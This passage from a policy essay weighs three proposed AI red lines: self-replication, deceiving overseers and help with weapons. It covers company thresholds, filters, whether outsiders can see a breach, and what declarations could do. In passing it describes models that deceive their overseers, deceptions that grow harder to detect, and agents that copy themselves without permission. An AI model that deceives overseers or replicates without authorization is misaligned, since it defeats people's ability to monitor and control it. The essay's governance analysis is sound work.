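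Companies therefore rely on faster tests and set their own thresholds. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with new kinds. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly distinguished helping novices with known threats from helping experts with new ones.

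A company whose model reaches the lower threshold must add safeguards, but it may still sell a model that could give dangerous help if filters block that help in practice. The Beijing scientists, who forbade the ability itself, would presumably object that filters can fail. A company would answer that a model with no dangerous knowledge of biology would be useless to people who develop medicines. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as over the lower threshold out of caution, which was not an admission that the model had helped anyone. But the companies' rule is plainly weaker than the scientists', and a declaration that said only "no help with weapons" would leave unclear which rule its signatories meant.

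A developer can comply with the weaker rule fairly well. It can train a model to refuse, run a separate filter over the conversation, and look for suspicious users. Unlike a measure against deception, a filter doesn't depend on the model's honesty. But no filter stops everything, and none of these measures protects weights that the developer has published.

Only some people can see a breach. A company can review conversations on its own service, and an outside tester can question any public model. But a tester who obtains a dangerous answer can't responsibly publish it, so the public has to take the tester's word that the breach was serious. That weakens public shaming, which works best when everyone can see the offense. If someone runs an open model on a private computer, there may be no witness.

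Companies would earn almost no direct profit from weapons assistance, because hardly any paying customers want a weapon. The indirect gain from loosening filters is larger, since strict filters annoy legitimate biologists, who may move to a competitor with looser ones. Still, companies would lose less by keeping strict filters than by giving up autonomous agents, and the loss would affect only a small part of most companies' business.

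### Are these red lines at all?

When campaigners launched the 2025 appeal, a critic objected that few of their examples were red lines, which the critic defined as thresholds that everyone can recognize and that trigger drastic action when crossed. Models improve gradually on replication tests, with no obvious stopping point, and they had arguably already begun to give some help with weapons. To show how loose the form was, the critic wrote some deliberately bad red lines, including one against AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population. If a slogan about jobs fits the form as well as a rule about pandemics, people may sign the same appeal with quite different policies in mind and disagree about it later.

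One of the campaign's defenders accepted that there was a gray area but denied that it defeated the proposal. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power also set limits, such as one catastrophe in 10,000 years of operation, that could have been ten times higher or lower. On this view, what matters is having a number that people act on. Governments could agree on the prohibition first, and a technical body could then write the criteria and revise them as the science improved. Some companies had already written thresholds that this body could compare and tighten.

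The reply works for weapons assistance, because researchers can measure how much a model helps and a committee can set a numerical limit. It also works for replication if the committee specifies the test, including which defenses the model has to overcome. It is weakest for deception because, unlike plane crashes, deceptions become harder to count as models get better at them. A committee could still set criteria for the developer's conduct, such as how many hours of outside testing a model must undergo and which results must delay its release.

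Postponing the criteria also has drawbacks that the campaigners' comparison leaves out. Until a technical body sets the threshold, developers know only that governments disapprove of some conduct in the area, not where the limit lies. The body can also loosen its criteria just as models are about to fail them. Anthropic's changes to its own replication threshold show how a limit can be relaxed without anyone announcing that the danger has passed. The defender's plan would be safer if the first text set provisional thresholds and required a public explanation for raising them.

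### What a declaration could still do

| Question | Self-replication | Deceiving overseers | Help with weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the line clear? | Partly; depends on what counts as approval and which test applies | No; intent and degree are both disputed | Partly; the purpose is clear, but "substantial" help is not |
| Can a breach be seen, and by whom? | Tests can show the ability, most easily in open models | Often by nobody; sometimes by the developer or a victim | By the company on its own service; rarely by the public |
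| Does breaching it pay? | Uncontrolled copying doesn't, but the skills behind it do | Not directly, but careless testing saves time | Hardly, apart from fewer complaints from scientists |
| Can the addressee comply? | By containment, until it publishes the weights | Not reliably; it can test and withhold a model | Mostly, through refusals and filters on models it runs |
| Is disapproval already shared? | Of uncontrolled copying, yes; of the ability, no | Yes in principle, but not on how much is too much | Yes, with treaties behind it |

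Coordination is the most promising mechanism left for self-replication. Developers would give up little by accepting a common rule on who may authorize a copy and how to record it, and each would benefit if customers and cloud providers recognized that rule. An official text that specified such a rule could become a focal point, since no settled custom competes with it. Employees could also cite the rule when an agent made a copy without permission. A mutual promise to keep the ability out of open models is less likely to hold, because a single developer could defeat its purpose by publishing a capable model.

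Declarations can do the least about a model's deception itself, because esteem and reputation depend on people finding out. They can do more about how a developer responds when it finds deception. An engineer at the company can see whether it reported the result, let outsiders examine it and delayed the release, and can cite the company's public promise if it did none of these. Such a promise could also reassure developers that would hold back a deceptive model if their rivals did the same, as long as outside evaluators can confirm that everyone is keeping it.

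Of the three prohibitions, the one on weapons assistance gives governments the most options. They can present a rule for AI as an interpretation of treaties they have already joined, which gives lawyers and regulators a familiar way to bring it into national law. The experts in London preferred this to negotiating a new treaty that might turn out weaker. The existing taboos on chemical and biological weapons could also extend to AI more easily than a new taboo could form. Repeating that it is wrong to help a terrorist would change few minds, because almost everyone already knows it. But a declaration could tell companies two things they don't yet know: how much help other companies and governments will tolerate, and whether filters are enough.
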